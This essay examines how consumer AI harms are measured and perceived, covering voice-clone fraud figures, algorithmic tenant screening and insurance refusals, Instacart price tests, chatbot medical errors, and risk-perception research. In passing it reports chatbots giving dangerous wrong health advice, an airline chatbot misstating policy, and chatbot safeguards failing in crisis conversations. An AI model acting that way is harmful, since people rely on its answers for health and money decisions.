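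One was radon in workplaces. A senior expert at Britain's radiation protection board suggested to Rothstein that the gas might cause as many as 250 lung cancers a year among people exposed at work, similar to the number of fatal workplace accidents. Britain had regulated the exposure since 1985, but by the time of Rothstein's research, fewer than 10,000 of the 110,000 workplaces in England and Wales had been tested. The expert thought testing the rest would take more than twenty years.

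The cost of testing does not explain the delay. A test cost about £160 on average and repairs about £1,500, and employers mostly cooperated. When one council in the Midlands asked 500 businesses to test, it had to serve enforcement notices on only 18.

The inspectors were generalists who looked for visible dangers, such as badly stored gas cylinders, and left radiation to a handful of specialists. They also tended to pursue employers who were at fault, and nobody is to blame for radon seeping out of the ground. Nobody rewarded them for taking an interest in it, either. "There is not a lot of kudos in pushing radon," a senior official told Rothstein. Unions and businesses did not raise the subject.

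His second case was about chemicals that leach into food from plastic packaging. Government surveys had found high levels in some foods, but according to a senior trading standards official, the results never reached the local inspectors who could have acted on them. One food inspector described the work as "politically-driven fire fighting". He said inspectors tested for pesticide residues if the press or the public pushed for it. Public attention thus helped determine what the inspectors treated as a risk.

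The third case had the most serious consequences. In 1989 and 1990 the British government banned certain cattle tissues, including the spinal cord, first from human food and then from animal feed, because they might carry BSE, or "mad cow disease". Meat inspectors compared BSE to scrapie, a sheep disease that scientists believed was harmless to people, and heard the government repeatedly assure the public that the danger was slight. As a result, they did not look hard for fragments of spinal cord, and officials barely enforced the ban on feed. The government vets who checked the inspectors' work believed the same assurances and reported that the work was satisfactory, so the ministry concluded that its bans were working.

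In 1995 a new national agency took over, but it hired the old inspectors, and many kept their old habits. Enforcement became strict only after inspectors were found to have passed contaminated carcasses as fit to eat and ministers ordered a disciplinary purge.

Rothstein identified five conditions in these cases that encourage institutional attenuation: unfamiliar risks that inspectors lack the expertise to judge, responsibility split among many bodies, a central government that passes difficult questions down, weak incentives to enforce, and separate working cultures among those who write rules and those who apply them. He acknowledged that three cases cannot show how common the problem is. He also chose regimes with weak enforcement, and some scientists dispute the estimates of radon deaths. The conditions still describe the oversight of consumer AI fairly well, since the technology is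 new and responsibility for it is split among consumer, housing, insurance, health and police authorities.

Attenuation can also lead to a later scandal. Fjæran (2021), in *Contributions to the Research on Risk Attenuation, Risk Amplification, Trust, and Stakeholder Involvement*, argued that the amplification most researchers study results largely from earlier attenuation. BSE followed this course, as did the chatbot deaths, which became a scandal years after Google's engineers had identified the weakness. A harm that gets little attention today may therefore get a great deal later, even if the hazard itself does not change.

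### Fraud with cloned voices and other AI tools

Voice cloning is probably the best-known form of AI-assisted fraud. A criminal uses a recording of someone's speech to generate new speech in that voice, then phones a relative with a story about an arrest or a kidnapping. In June 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call in which she heard what she thought was her daughter sobbing and a man demanded a ransom. She found out her daughter was safe before paying anything. News organizations in many countries covered her story, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already warned consumers about such calls that March.

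The public therefore knew about voice cloning early on. But nobody has publicly confirmed that a program produced the voice DeStefano heard, and she testified that the police had treated the call as a prank. Although millions of people read about the call, it may not appear in the crime figures.

The best official figures come from complaints filed online with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Its report on 2025, published in April 2026, was the first with a separate section on AI. It listed 22,364 AI-related complaints, about 2% of the roughly one million complaints about internet crime of all kinds. Losses from the AI-related cases were about $893 million, or about 4% of the $20.9 billion total. More than two-thirds of the AI-related losses came from investment schemes, which often use fake videos of celebrities or fake financial advisers. Calls from a supposed relative in distress,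 the type of AI fraud most familiar from the news, accounted for far less.

The 4% figure is a poor guide to the real share because it depends on victims' reports, and many victims cannot tell whether they dealt with AI. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played recordings of real and cloned voices to volunteers, who took a clone for the person it imitated about 80% of the time and recognized a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. Text is even harder to judge, because a victim who gets a fluent message from a stranger has no way to know whether the stranger wrote it. Victims can also mistakenly blame AI for the work of a good human mimic.

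Most fraud victims do not report it. Americans reported losing about $10 billion to fraud in 2023, according to the FTC, which estimated that the true total, including unreported losses, was between $23.7 billion and $158.3 billion. The range is wide because nobody knows how often people who lose very large sums tell the authorities. Some victims keep quiet because they are ashamed. In a 2015 survey of fraud victims for the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education body, nearly half blamed themselves. Someone who sent money to a cloned voice or a fictitious lover may not tell even close family.

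The FTC received reports of $12.5 billion in fraud losses for 2024. Its annual tables sort these losses by type of scam, contact method and payment method. The tables have no category for AI, so they can show that fraud is growing but not how much AI contributes.

Private companies have tried to fill the gap, with mixed results. The security firm McAfee surveyed about 7,000 people in seven countries in 2023 and reported that one in four had experienced an AI voice scam or knew somebody who had. Respondents had no reliable way to know whether a scam had used an AI voice, and McAfee sells protection against scams. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The $12.3 billion is close to the total internet crime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2023, with or without AI, although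 people often quote the forecast as a measure of AI fraud.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, used a method that does not depend on victims, looking instead for scam operations that had sent money to sellers of AI tools such as face-swapping software. In its 2026 report on crypto crime, these operations took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those without such payments. The difference suggests that AI matters more than one would conclude from the FBI's 4%. It does not prove that AI made the scams more profitable, because big operations can afford more tools of every kind. The method also cannot detect criminals who use only free chatbots.

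Even a complete record of which criminals used AI would not show how many of their frauds would have failed without it. Gangs ran kidnapping hoaxes and romance scams long before voice cloning existed. The reported $893 million is best read as the amount victims lost in cases where someone noticed or suspected AI. The amount AI added to fraud losses overall could be smaller or many times larger.

### Automated refusals and prices

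A fraud victim at least knows that money is missing, but someone refused an apartment by a program may not know that the decision was wrong or that a program made it. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a government housing voucher, applied for an apartment. The management company wrote to her that a screening service had denied her tenancy. She sent references showing more than 15 years of on-time rent payments. The company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

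The service, SafeRent, scored each applicant. Louis and others sued, alleging that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it gave too much weight to credit history and none to the voucher, which guaranteed the landlord a large part of the rent. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting fault, and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless independent experts validated the score. *The Guardian* reported that the case involved more than 400 tenants.

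That figure includes only Massachusetts voucher holders covered by one lawsuit. SafeRent and its competitors screen applicants nationwide, and no public agency records how many are refused a home because of their score. Louis also had an unusual advantage because the refusal mentioned the screening service. American law requires landlords who reject someone because of a screening report to name the company that supplied it. But the applicant still cannot see how the program would have scored a similar person of another race, which is the comparison a discrimination claim requires.

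Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than others. Louis had relied on this theory. The government made this decision openly, whereas Rothstein described a gradual loss of awareness, but in either situation inspectors are likely to neglect a type of case they get no credit for.

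#### Health insurance

Automated refusals of medical care have had far more publicity. In 2023 the medical news site STAT published an investigation of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owned the company that ran it. That November, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his stay in a nursing home after less than three weeks of therapy, and his family paid for about a year of care until he died. Coverage surged again in December 2024, after a gunman killed the head of UnitedHealth's insurance business.

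News stories about the suit often repeated the claim that the program had a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs derived this figure from the share of refusals that were reversed when patients appealed, and by their account only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversals are weak evidence of how often the program was wrong about the other 99.8%. UnitedHealth replied that the program only guided its staff and did not decide coverage. In 2025 a judge let part of the case continue without deciding who was right.

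Broader data also show that most people accept a refusal, though by a smaller margin. KFF, a health policy research organization, analyzed records from private insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public insurance program for older people. In 2023 these insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. About 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. Some were surely correct, and the records do not show which involved an algorithm.

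Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee obtained internal documents and reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. The timing suggests that automation contributed, but other policy changes during those years could also have raised the rate. Although the hazard is well known, a patient still cannot trace her own refusal to a program, because a doctor or another employee signs it.

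#### Prices

Small overcharges are harder to notice than refusals, since the customer gets what she ordered. In 2025 Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers to put the same groceries into their carts on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price. The highest price for an item was as much as 23% above the lowest, and the total for the same basket typically varied by about 7%. Instacart had been letting stores run price experiments with its own AI software.

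The two groups estimated that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That assumes the family is consistently charged the higher prices, but Instacart said it assigned prices at random and did not use personal data. If so, many customers would have paid a little more on some days and less on others, partly offsetting their losses. Nobody outside the company knows how many people paid extra or how much.

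News organizations widely covered the results the groups published in December 2025, and Instacart ended the experiments within two weeks. The price differences had gone unnoticed because each shopper saw only one price. Once hundreds of people compared their screens, reporters could write about a famous company using numbers anyone could check.

Comparing outcomes can also mislead people. In 2019 a software developer with a large online following complained that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The complaint spread quickly, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation. After reviewing data on nearly 400,000 applicants, it reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The couple could compare their limits, but only the regulator could test whether discrimination explained the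 difference. Other applicants may face real discrimination without noticing it because they have no one to compare themselves with.

### Wrong answers, especially about health

Wrong answers from chatbots reach more people than any other harm in this section. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The total harm depends on how often the answers are wrong, how often people follow the wrong ones and what happens to those who do. Researchers have studied error rates a good deal, but have done less work on how often people follow wrong answers and almost none on the consequences.

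The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organized the largest test of 2025 on how AI assistants answer everyday questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The graders worked for organizations that compete with these products for readers, although they used common criteria. A reader who is misinformed about who holds some office loses very little and will probably never find out, and so has no reason to complain.

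Errors about health can do much more harm. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot that OpenAI had launched the month before. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients, varied details such as race and sex to get 960 answers, and compared the advice with doctors' judgments of how urgently each patient needed care. The program recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it underrated 52% of the emergencies overall. For a dangerous complication of diabetes, for instance, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency room. OpenAI objected that people do not normally use the product this way, since a real user can answer follow-up questions. The researchers also chose difficult cases on purpose, so 52% is not the failure rate for ordinary users.

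Bean and colleagues at Oxford studied real conversations in a randomized trial published in the same journal that month. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

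The transcripts explain much of the gap. Users left out important symptoms, and when a model mentioned the right condition among several others, they often failed to pick it out. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain hemorrhage in similar words. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. All three models are now obsolete, and newer ones may respond with better questions. But the trial showed that users can overlook a model's correct answer, which tests of the model alone cannot detect.

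Such errors are hard for users to spot. In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues (2025), published in *NEJM AI*, 300 people could not reliably tell doctors' answers to medical questions from a language model's. They also rated the model's inaccurate answers as trustworthy and said they would be likely to follow them, though some would presumably have been more careful if their own health had been at stake.

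Surveys can show what people did after getting advice from AI, but not whether it harmed them. In a KFF poll published in March 2026, roughly a third of American adults said they had used AI for health information in the past year. About four in ten of those who had asked about their physical health had not followed up with a doctor. Not following up is sensible for a mild cold but could be fatal after a wrong answer about chest pain.

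Doctors occasionally see the results of wrong advice. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide, a toxic compound, instead of table salt. He arrived at the hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and he stayed for three weeks. Newspapers around the world reported the case. The doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so they could not establish what it had told him. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT themselves, its answer mentioned bromide without a specific health warning.

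Even in this case, where the poison was rare and the patient explained what he had done, the cause remained partly uncertain. Someone who delays treatment for a common disease after a reassuring answer from a chatbot will look like any other patient who came in late, and if he dies, the death certificate will name the disease. The doctor may not ask about chatbots, and the patient may have forgotten the conversation or be embarrassed to mention it.

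People who lose money because of a chatbot's wrong answer may have better evidence of the harm but little reason to pursue a claim. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people traveling to a funeral. It wrongly told him that he could claim one after his trip, and he kept a screenshot. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, and the ruling made news internationally. Few people would spend more than a year on a claim of that size, and a company can privately refund those who do complain.

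Public databases do little to correct for this. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project that catalogs harms from AI, draws mostly on news reports, so it tends to omit harms that journalists don't cover. American manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration when a product may have caused a death or serious injury, but general-purpose chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, so their makers have no such duty. The Seattle doctors made their patient's case known by writing it up for a medical journal.

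## The view that vivid cases distort priorities

One explanation of uneven attention holds that the public worries about the harms it can picture, whether or not they do the most damage. Megan Garcia could tell a Senate subcommittee about her son's last messages, but nobody could do the same for the typical victim of a chatbot's bad medical advice, because nobody knows who that is. In *Precautions against What* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein blamed a mental shortcut that makes some risks stand out "whatever their actual magnitude". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote as pmarca in *Availability Cascades*, "Many important topics never trigger cascades; many unimportant topics do trigger cascades." If they are right, a society that follows its outrage will direct its safety effort at the most memorable harms and neglect larger ones.

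### Memory as a guide to frequency

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it. They called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable, such as heavy news coverage or horror.

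People's judgments seem to depend on how easy remembering feels as well as on what they remember. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) give the example of a husband who quickly remembers evidence that he loves his wife and takes the speed as further evidence. They pooled hundreds of experimental results and found a medium-sized effect, though selective publication had probably inflated it. The feeling of ease explained no more than about half of the effect.

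In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to compare 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, participants judged which cause killed more Americans and by what factor. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents were 25 times as deadly. Most also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

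People did better than these examples suggest. They could generally tell which of two causes killed more people when one killed at least twice as many as the other. Some of their errors were also unrelated to how dramatic a cause was, such as a general tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic looked in newspapers for a source of the errors. In a 1979 study of two American papers, they found about three times as many articles on homicides as on all diseases together, and the homicide articles were much longer, according to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*. In the figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, diseases killed about 92 times as many Americans as homicide did. Counting only these two causes, homicide has 75% of the articles and about 1.1% of the deaths, so its attention ratio is about 70. The ratio for disease is about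 0.25. American news still has a similar slant. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) summarizes a comparison in which two national newspapers and Fox News reported heavily on homicides and drug overdoses but lightly on heart disease and cancer.

The newspapers' preferences resembled the mistakes people had made in the experiments, and many social scientists concluded that coverage had caused them. But editors may also print stories about murder because their readers already fear it. *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024) pointed out that the original researchers had never tested these patterns statistically. Its subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", sums up its conclusion. If it is correct, news coverage favors dramatic deaths, but the claim that this distorts people's estimates needs better evidence.

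### One person against a number

Experiments on news stories test that claim more directly. Communication researchers call a single case that illustrates a larger problem an "exemplar", and they suspect that readers remember the exemplar and forget the statistics beside it. *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994) describes an experiment that used several versions of a magazine story about carjacking. The victims' experiences were close to typical in some versions and extreme in others, and the statistics were either vague or precise. People who read the most extreme cases thought carjacking was a more serious national problem than other readers did.

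Later work supports the idea, with reservations. A pooled analysis of 26 comparisons involving 5,480 people found that messages with an illustrative case were more persuasive than messages with only statistics or no such case. Another pooled analysis found the clearest effects on people's estimates of how common something is or what the public thinks, but those effects looked less reliable once the analysts accounted for overlap among the measurements.

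Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, measured a related preference through charitable donations. An experimenter paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 in one-dollar bills to fill out an unrelated survey. Each person then read a charity letter and could donate any of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others described food shortages affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading about the food shortages.

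Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave an average of only $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the millions, the latter about the same as without the lesson. A further experiment with 159 people added a letter that contained both Rokia's story and the statistics. The average gift was $2.38 for Rokia's story alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and $1.43 for the two together. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story lowered the average gift by almost a dollar, which fits poorly with the idea that people ignore statistics when they have a person to think about.

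The results also count against trying to correct the public's priorities by making people more analytical. The lesson made people treat the two kinds of victim more equally, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. If the same happened with AI, people who learned to discount the story of one dead teenager would not start worrying about tenants whom software had wrongly rejected. Small and colleagues suggested that identified victims might attract money to the wrong places and still increase the total given. Sympathy can be wasteful, though. Loewenstein and Small note that after the September 11 attacks, Americans gave so much blood, even though demand had not risen, that a large surplus had to be thrown away.

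FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the donation experiments, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and classifies it as failed. Their results imply that the type of victim explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. In 2016, Lee and Feeley had pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between the type of victim and people's responses. When Maier and colleagues adjusted that estimate for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings, it fell to 0.002.

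A replication of a related experiment, with 1,835 American participants, also found no sign that people would give more to a single victim or to one with a name and a picture. The donations were hypothetical, which makes this a weaker test than one using real money, but the pooled estimate is so close to zero that real money seems unlikely to change the result. Reporters and lawyers still need a particular person to build a story or a lawsuit around. But these experiments no longer provide good evidence that the public automatically cares more about one named victim than about a million anonymous ones.

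### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argued that people's influence on one another, and not just individual psychology, explains why millions become alarmed about the same hazard at the same time. In an availability cascade, people who voice a worry make it more plausible to others and easier for them to recall, so more people voice it. Some join because they know little about the hazard and assume that others know more. This is often a sensible way to save time, but everyone may be relying on everyone else. Others join, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they want approval. If a plane crash frightens millions of people separately, a cascade starts only when their fear frightens others.

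Kuran and Sunstein called the people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Their main example was Lois Gibbs, who lived near Love Canal, where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. After reading alarming stories in the local newspaper in 1978, she went door to door, led the homeowners' association and eventually appeared on national television. She later wrote that the residents once brought two coffins, one child-sized, to the capitol in Albany to keep reporters interested.

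Officials had reasons to go along. The governor of New York was in a close race for re-election, and anyone who questioned the frightening studies risked being accused of a cover-up. In 1980 the governor appointed a panel of experts, which endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings had little effect. The government moved hundreds of families, and Congress passed a national cleanup law that year. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved the site was a significant danger to anyone. Tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year at the time but received much less political attention.

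They gave a similar account of Alar, a chemical that farmers used on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that it would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television program *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The group wanted the story "to achieve a life of its own", and shops and schools had already removed apples by the time the Environmental Protection Agency announced a lower estimate of one in 111,000, which it later reduced to one in 250,000.

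Kuran and Sunstein chose both cases because they thought the science did not justify the response, so neither is a neutral test of the theory. They also cited a rival view that the science behind the Alar scare was solid, and joked that by opening with memorable stories they were exploiting the availability heuristic in their own readers.

Kuran and Sunstein thought that cascades could also do good. Their list of movements that spread in this way includes the struggle for Black civil rights and the campaign against smoking. They wrote that availability entrepreneurs can overcome "public torpor" and sometimes perform vital services. In one of their examples, American news organizations often run stories around Christmas falsely suggesting that suicides rise during the holidays. Kuran and Sunstein traced the stories partly to suicide hotlines, which raise money at that time of year. They noted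 that publicity about suicide can lead to more suicides, but thought the money might save more lives than were lost because of the stories.

Garcia, like Gibbs, was a mother without political office who turned a local tragedy into a national issue and could speak with an authority that officials found hard to challenge. Later plaintiffs, lawyers and reporters could refer back to Garcia's case, which made each new death easier to recognize as part of a pattern. But true and false warnings can spread through the same kind of cascade, so only evidence about the hazard can show whether the pattern is real.

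### Whether AI coverage has become a panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied coverage of technology for two decades, thinks reporting on AI has turned into "mass hysteria". She argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that editors prefer frightening stories because people read them. A journalist at *The Guardian* said its article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its article on best-case ones. In 2023 Kevin Roose, who later wrote about Setzer's death, published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the most-read stories in the history of *The New York Times*. Weiss-Blatt also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI.

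She is writing mainly about warnings that AI will wipe out humanity. Unlike consumer AI harm, extinction has no victims yet, so reporters have no individual case to describe. One of the journalists she interviewed pointed out that the images come from films instead. Tversky and Kahneman's theory allows for this because it covers events people can easily imagine as well as those they remember. Much of her argument concerns the wealthy donors and organizations that spread the extinction warnings. That part does not apply to Garcia or to the schoolgirls in Almendralejo, who were describing things that had happened to them or their families.

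Weiss-Blatt's point about readers also applies to shocking chat logs, which newspapers have the same commercial reason to publish as predictions of doom. But the popularity of frightening stories does not show that they are exaggerated. Another journalist she interviewed, Ryan Heath, gave a respectable reason for the negative slant: "There's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI." Weiss-Blatt also relies on some of the most lurid headlines of 2023, so her readers may overestimate how typical such headlines were.

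### What a count of chatbot suicides can prove

The best argument for caution about vivid cases needs no psychology at all. When hundreds of millions of people use a product, many of them will die by suicide even if the product has no effect on them. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, the expected number would be:

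800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year

That is nearly 1,400 a week. The figure is rough because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population, and suicide rates vary widely by age, sex and country. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, the total would be 40,000 a year. Any plausible rate gives a total far larger than the few dozen lawsuits that have shaped public opinion.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. This figure counts living people whose messages suggest that they may be in danger, most of whom will not die by suicide, so it is not comparable to an expected number of deaths.

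The 1.2 million could also be far off in either direction. OpenAI warned that catching most of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand each week, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, two-thirds of the 1.2 million. The estimate also covers only explicit signs, so it would probably miss someone who, like Setzer, hinted at suicide by talking about "coming home".

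A count of cases cannot show that a chatbot causes suicides. Suppose only 1% of the 72,000 people had told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts. Then 720 families a year could find a distressing conversation in a dead relative's account, even if ChatGPT had not changed any outcome. Reporters could publish a new case almost every day for years without learning whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less common.

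The same arithmetic cannot show that ChatGPT is harmless. If it raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, too few to detect in a total of 72,000. If it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent as many, and the people it saved would have no reason to sue or call a reporter. The lawsuits can therefore reveal possible harm but not possible benefit.

The background rate also doesn't settle whether the accusation in a particular lawsuit is true. A court can ask whether certain replies contributed to one person's death without knowing the average effect on everyone else, just as it can find that a faulty brake caused a crash without knowing whether cars save lives overall. A chatbot could help most distressed users and still have a dangerous weakness that its maker ought to fix. People who think outrage carries information would add that the transcripts may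 have signal value, because they show how a company's safeguards perform when someone needs them.

To find the average effect, researchers would have to compare suicide rates between users and similar people who do not use chatbots. Comparing users with non-users without matching them could mislead, because people who are already lonely or depressed may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. The suicide rate would then be higher among users even if the conversations did some good. Matching the two groups by age, sex, country and psychiatric history would help, but researchers could never be sure they had matched them on everything important.

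A sudden change to a product offers a better test. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut by 65% the share of ChatGPT's responses about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. That figure doesn't measure what happened to the people who read the responses. If a company released such an update to a random half of its users a few months before the rest, researchers could link its records to death registers and compare deaths in the two groups. Delaying a safety improvement on purpose would raise an ethical problem, though companies often release updates in stages anyway.

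Suicide is so rare that, by the usual statistical standards, a one-year study would need about 260,000 people in each group to detect a doubling of the rate from 9 per 100,000, and about 18 million in each to detect a 10% increase. Few academic researchers could recruit that many people. OpenAI has enough users, but it would need their death records, and outside researchers would need the company's cooperation.

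## The view that outrage carries information

Death tolls leave out much of what people want to know about a danger, such as whether the victims accepted the risk, who could have prevented the harm and whether something worse may follow. A parent who is more alarmed by one death linked to a chatbot than by thousands of wrong answers about health may know the numbers and still have good reasons for the difference.

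### What people mean by risk

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students ranked nuclear power first. Experts ranked it 20th, behind swimming and bicycles.

The students and League members ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk of all 30, even though both groups gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They ranked it first largely because they thought a single disastrous year could kill enormous numbers. So vivid cases had not simply made them overestimate how often it kills people. Telling them the true death toll would have changed little, since they already believed it was small.

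Slovic's group then asked people to rate hazards on many scales, an approach known as psychometric research. The ratings fell into two main clusters. One, called dread, combined lack of control, involuntary exposure, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The other concerned how new, invisible or poorly understood a hazard was. The more dread people reported, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate the hazard. Experts' rankings of the hazards mostly followed the number of deaths each caused per year.

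Several of these preferences are easy to defend. People who live downwind of a factory have not accepted its smoke in the way that a skier has accepted the danger of a fall. People who control a danger can stop when it gets worse, whereas a company in control may profit from carrying on. Others are less sensible. Most people feel safer driving than riding as a passenger, although the driver and passenger are in the same car. Slovic concluded in 1987 that public attitudes contained "wisdom as well as error".

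### Hazard plus outrage

Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, condensed this research into a formula in the November issue of EPA Journal (1987). He used "hazard" for what experts usually mean by risk, the expected number of deaths a year, and "outrage" for everything else that alarms people:

risk = hazard + outrage

Sandman wrote that researchers had identified more than 20 outrage factors, including fairness, morality, dread and whether the agency in charge listens to people. He asked readers to compare a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country with one that has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighborhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. The expected toll is the same, because a tenth of 5,000 is 500 deaths in ten years, or 50 a year. He thought the public would probably accept the first hazard and certainly reject the second. He considered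 such reactions part of what "risk" means, not distortions of it.

Nobody can calculate the formula, because outrage has no unit that could be added to deaths. The definition is also too broad. Sandman's list includes memorability, and he wrote that a memorable accident makes a risk easier to imagine and therefore, by his definition, riskier. Tversky and Kahneman had treated this effect as a source of error, but under Sandman's definition nobody can be misled by a vivid case. The argument is stronger without memorability, because consent, control and fairness matter morally in a way that a striking image does not.

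Sandman thought the public sometimes directed its anger at the wrong hazards. He advised officials to make serious hazards more outrageous and modest ones less so, which requires judging the hazard separately from the outrage. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* (Sandman, 1994), he put the correlation between public concern and actual harm at about 0.2, which means that differences in harm account for only about 4% of the variation in concern. Outrage is therefore a poor guide to how many people a hazard hurts, and any information it carries must mostly be about something else.

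Outrage may carry information about the conduct of the people in charge. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) reports two experiments in which participants read invented news stories about a public agency dealing with a local hazard. They judged the risk to be greater when the story described meetings full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. Readers did not have to take the agency's figures at face value. An agency that brushes off residents may also be careless with its measurements, which is some reason to give its reassurances less weight.

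The outrage factors fit some consumer AI harms well. The women whom Grok digitally undressed had not agreed to it, could not prevent it and got nothing in return. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash chooses to ask and can ignore the answer. This helps explain why wrong medical advice causes little anger, however much damage it does.

But by the same criteria, automated tenant screening should cause outrage too. Mary Louis did not choose to be scored, the score seemed unfair to her, and the landlord's company refused to hear an appeal. Few people reacted until she sued, because few knew about it. Outrage can only carry information about harms that somebody has noticed, so the lack of outrage about tenant screening or medical advice is no evidence that either is safe.

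### What one accident can reveal

According to the argument from signal value, one failure of a new technology can reveal a good deal about future risk, because the technology has no long safety record of the kind that railways have. Slovic found that people saw the most ominous signals in accidents involving hazards that they dreaded and considered poorly understood.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail in one crisis conversation in a million if they are sound and one in a thousand if they are faulty. An observer thinks there is a 10% chance that they are faulty. She picks one crisis conversation at random and finds a failure. That result is 1,000 times more likely if the safeguards are faulty, so the odds of a fault rise from 1:9 to 1,000:9, and she should now be about 99% sure that they are faulty.

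She would be right to change her mind so sharply after one case, even if nobody had been hurt. An observer who already knew the failure rate from years of records would barely change her mind.

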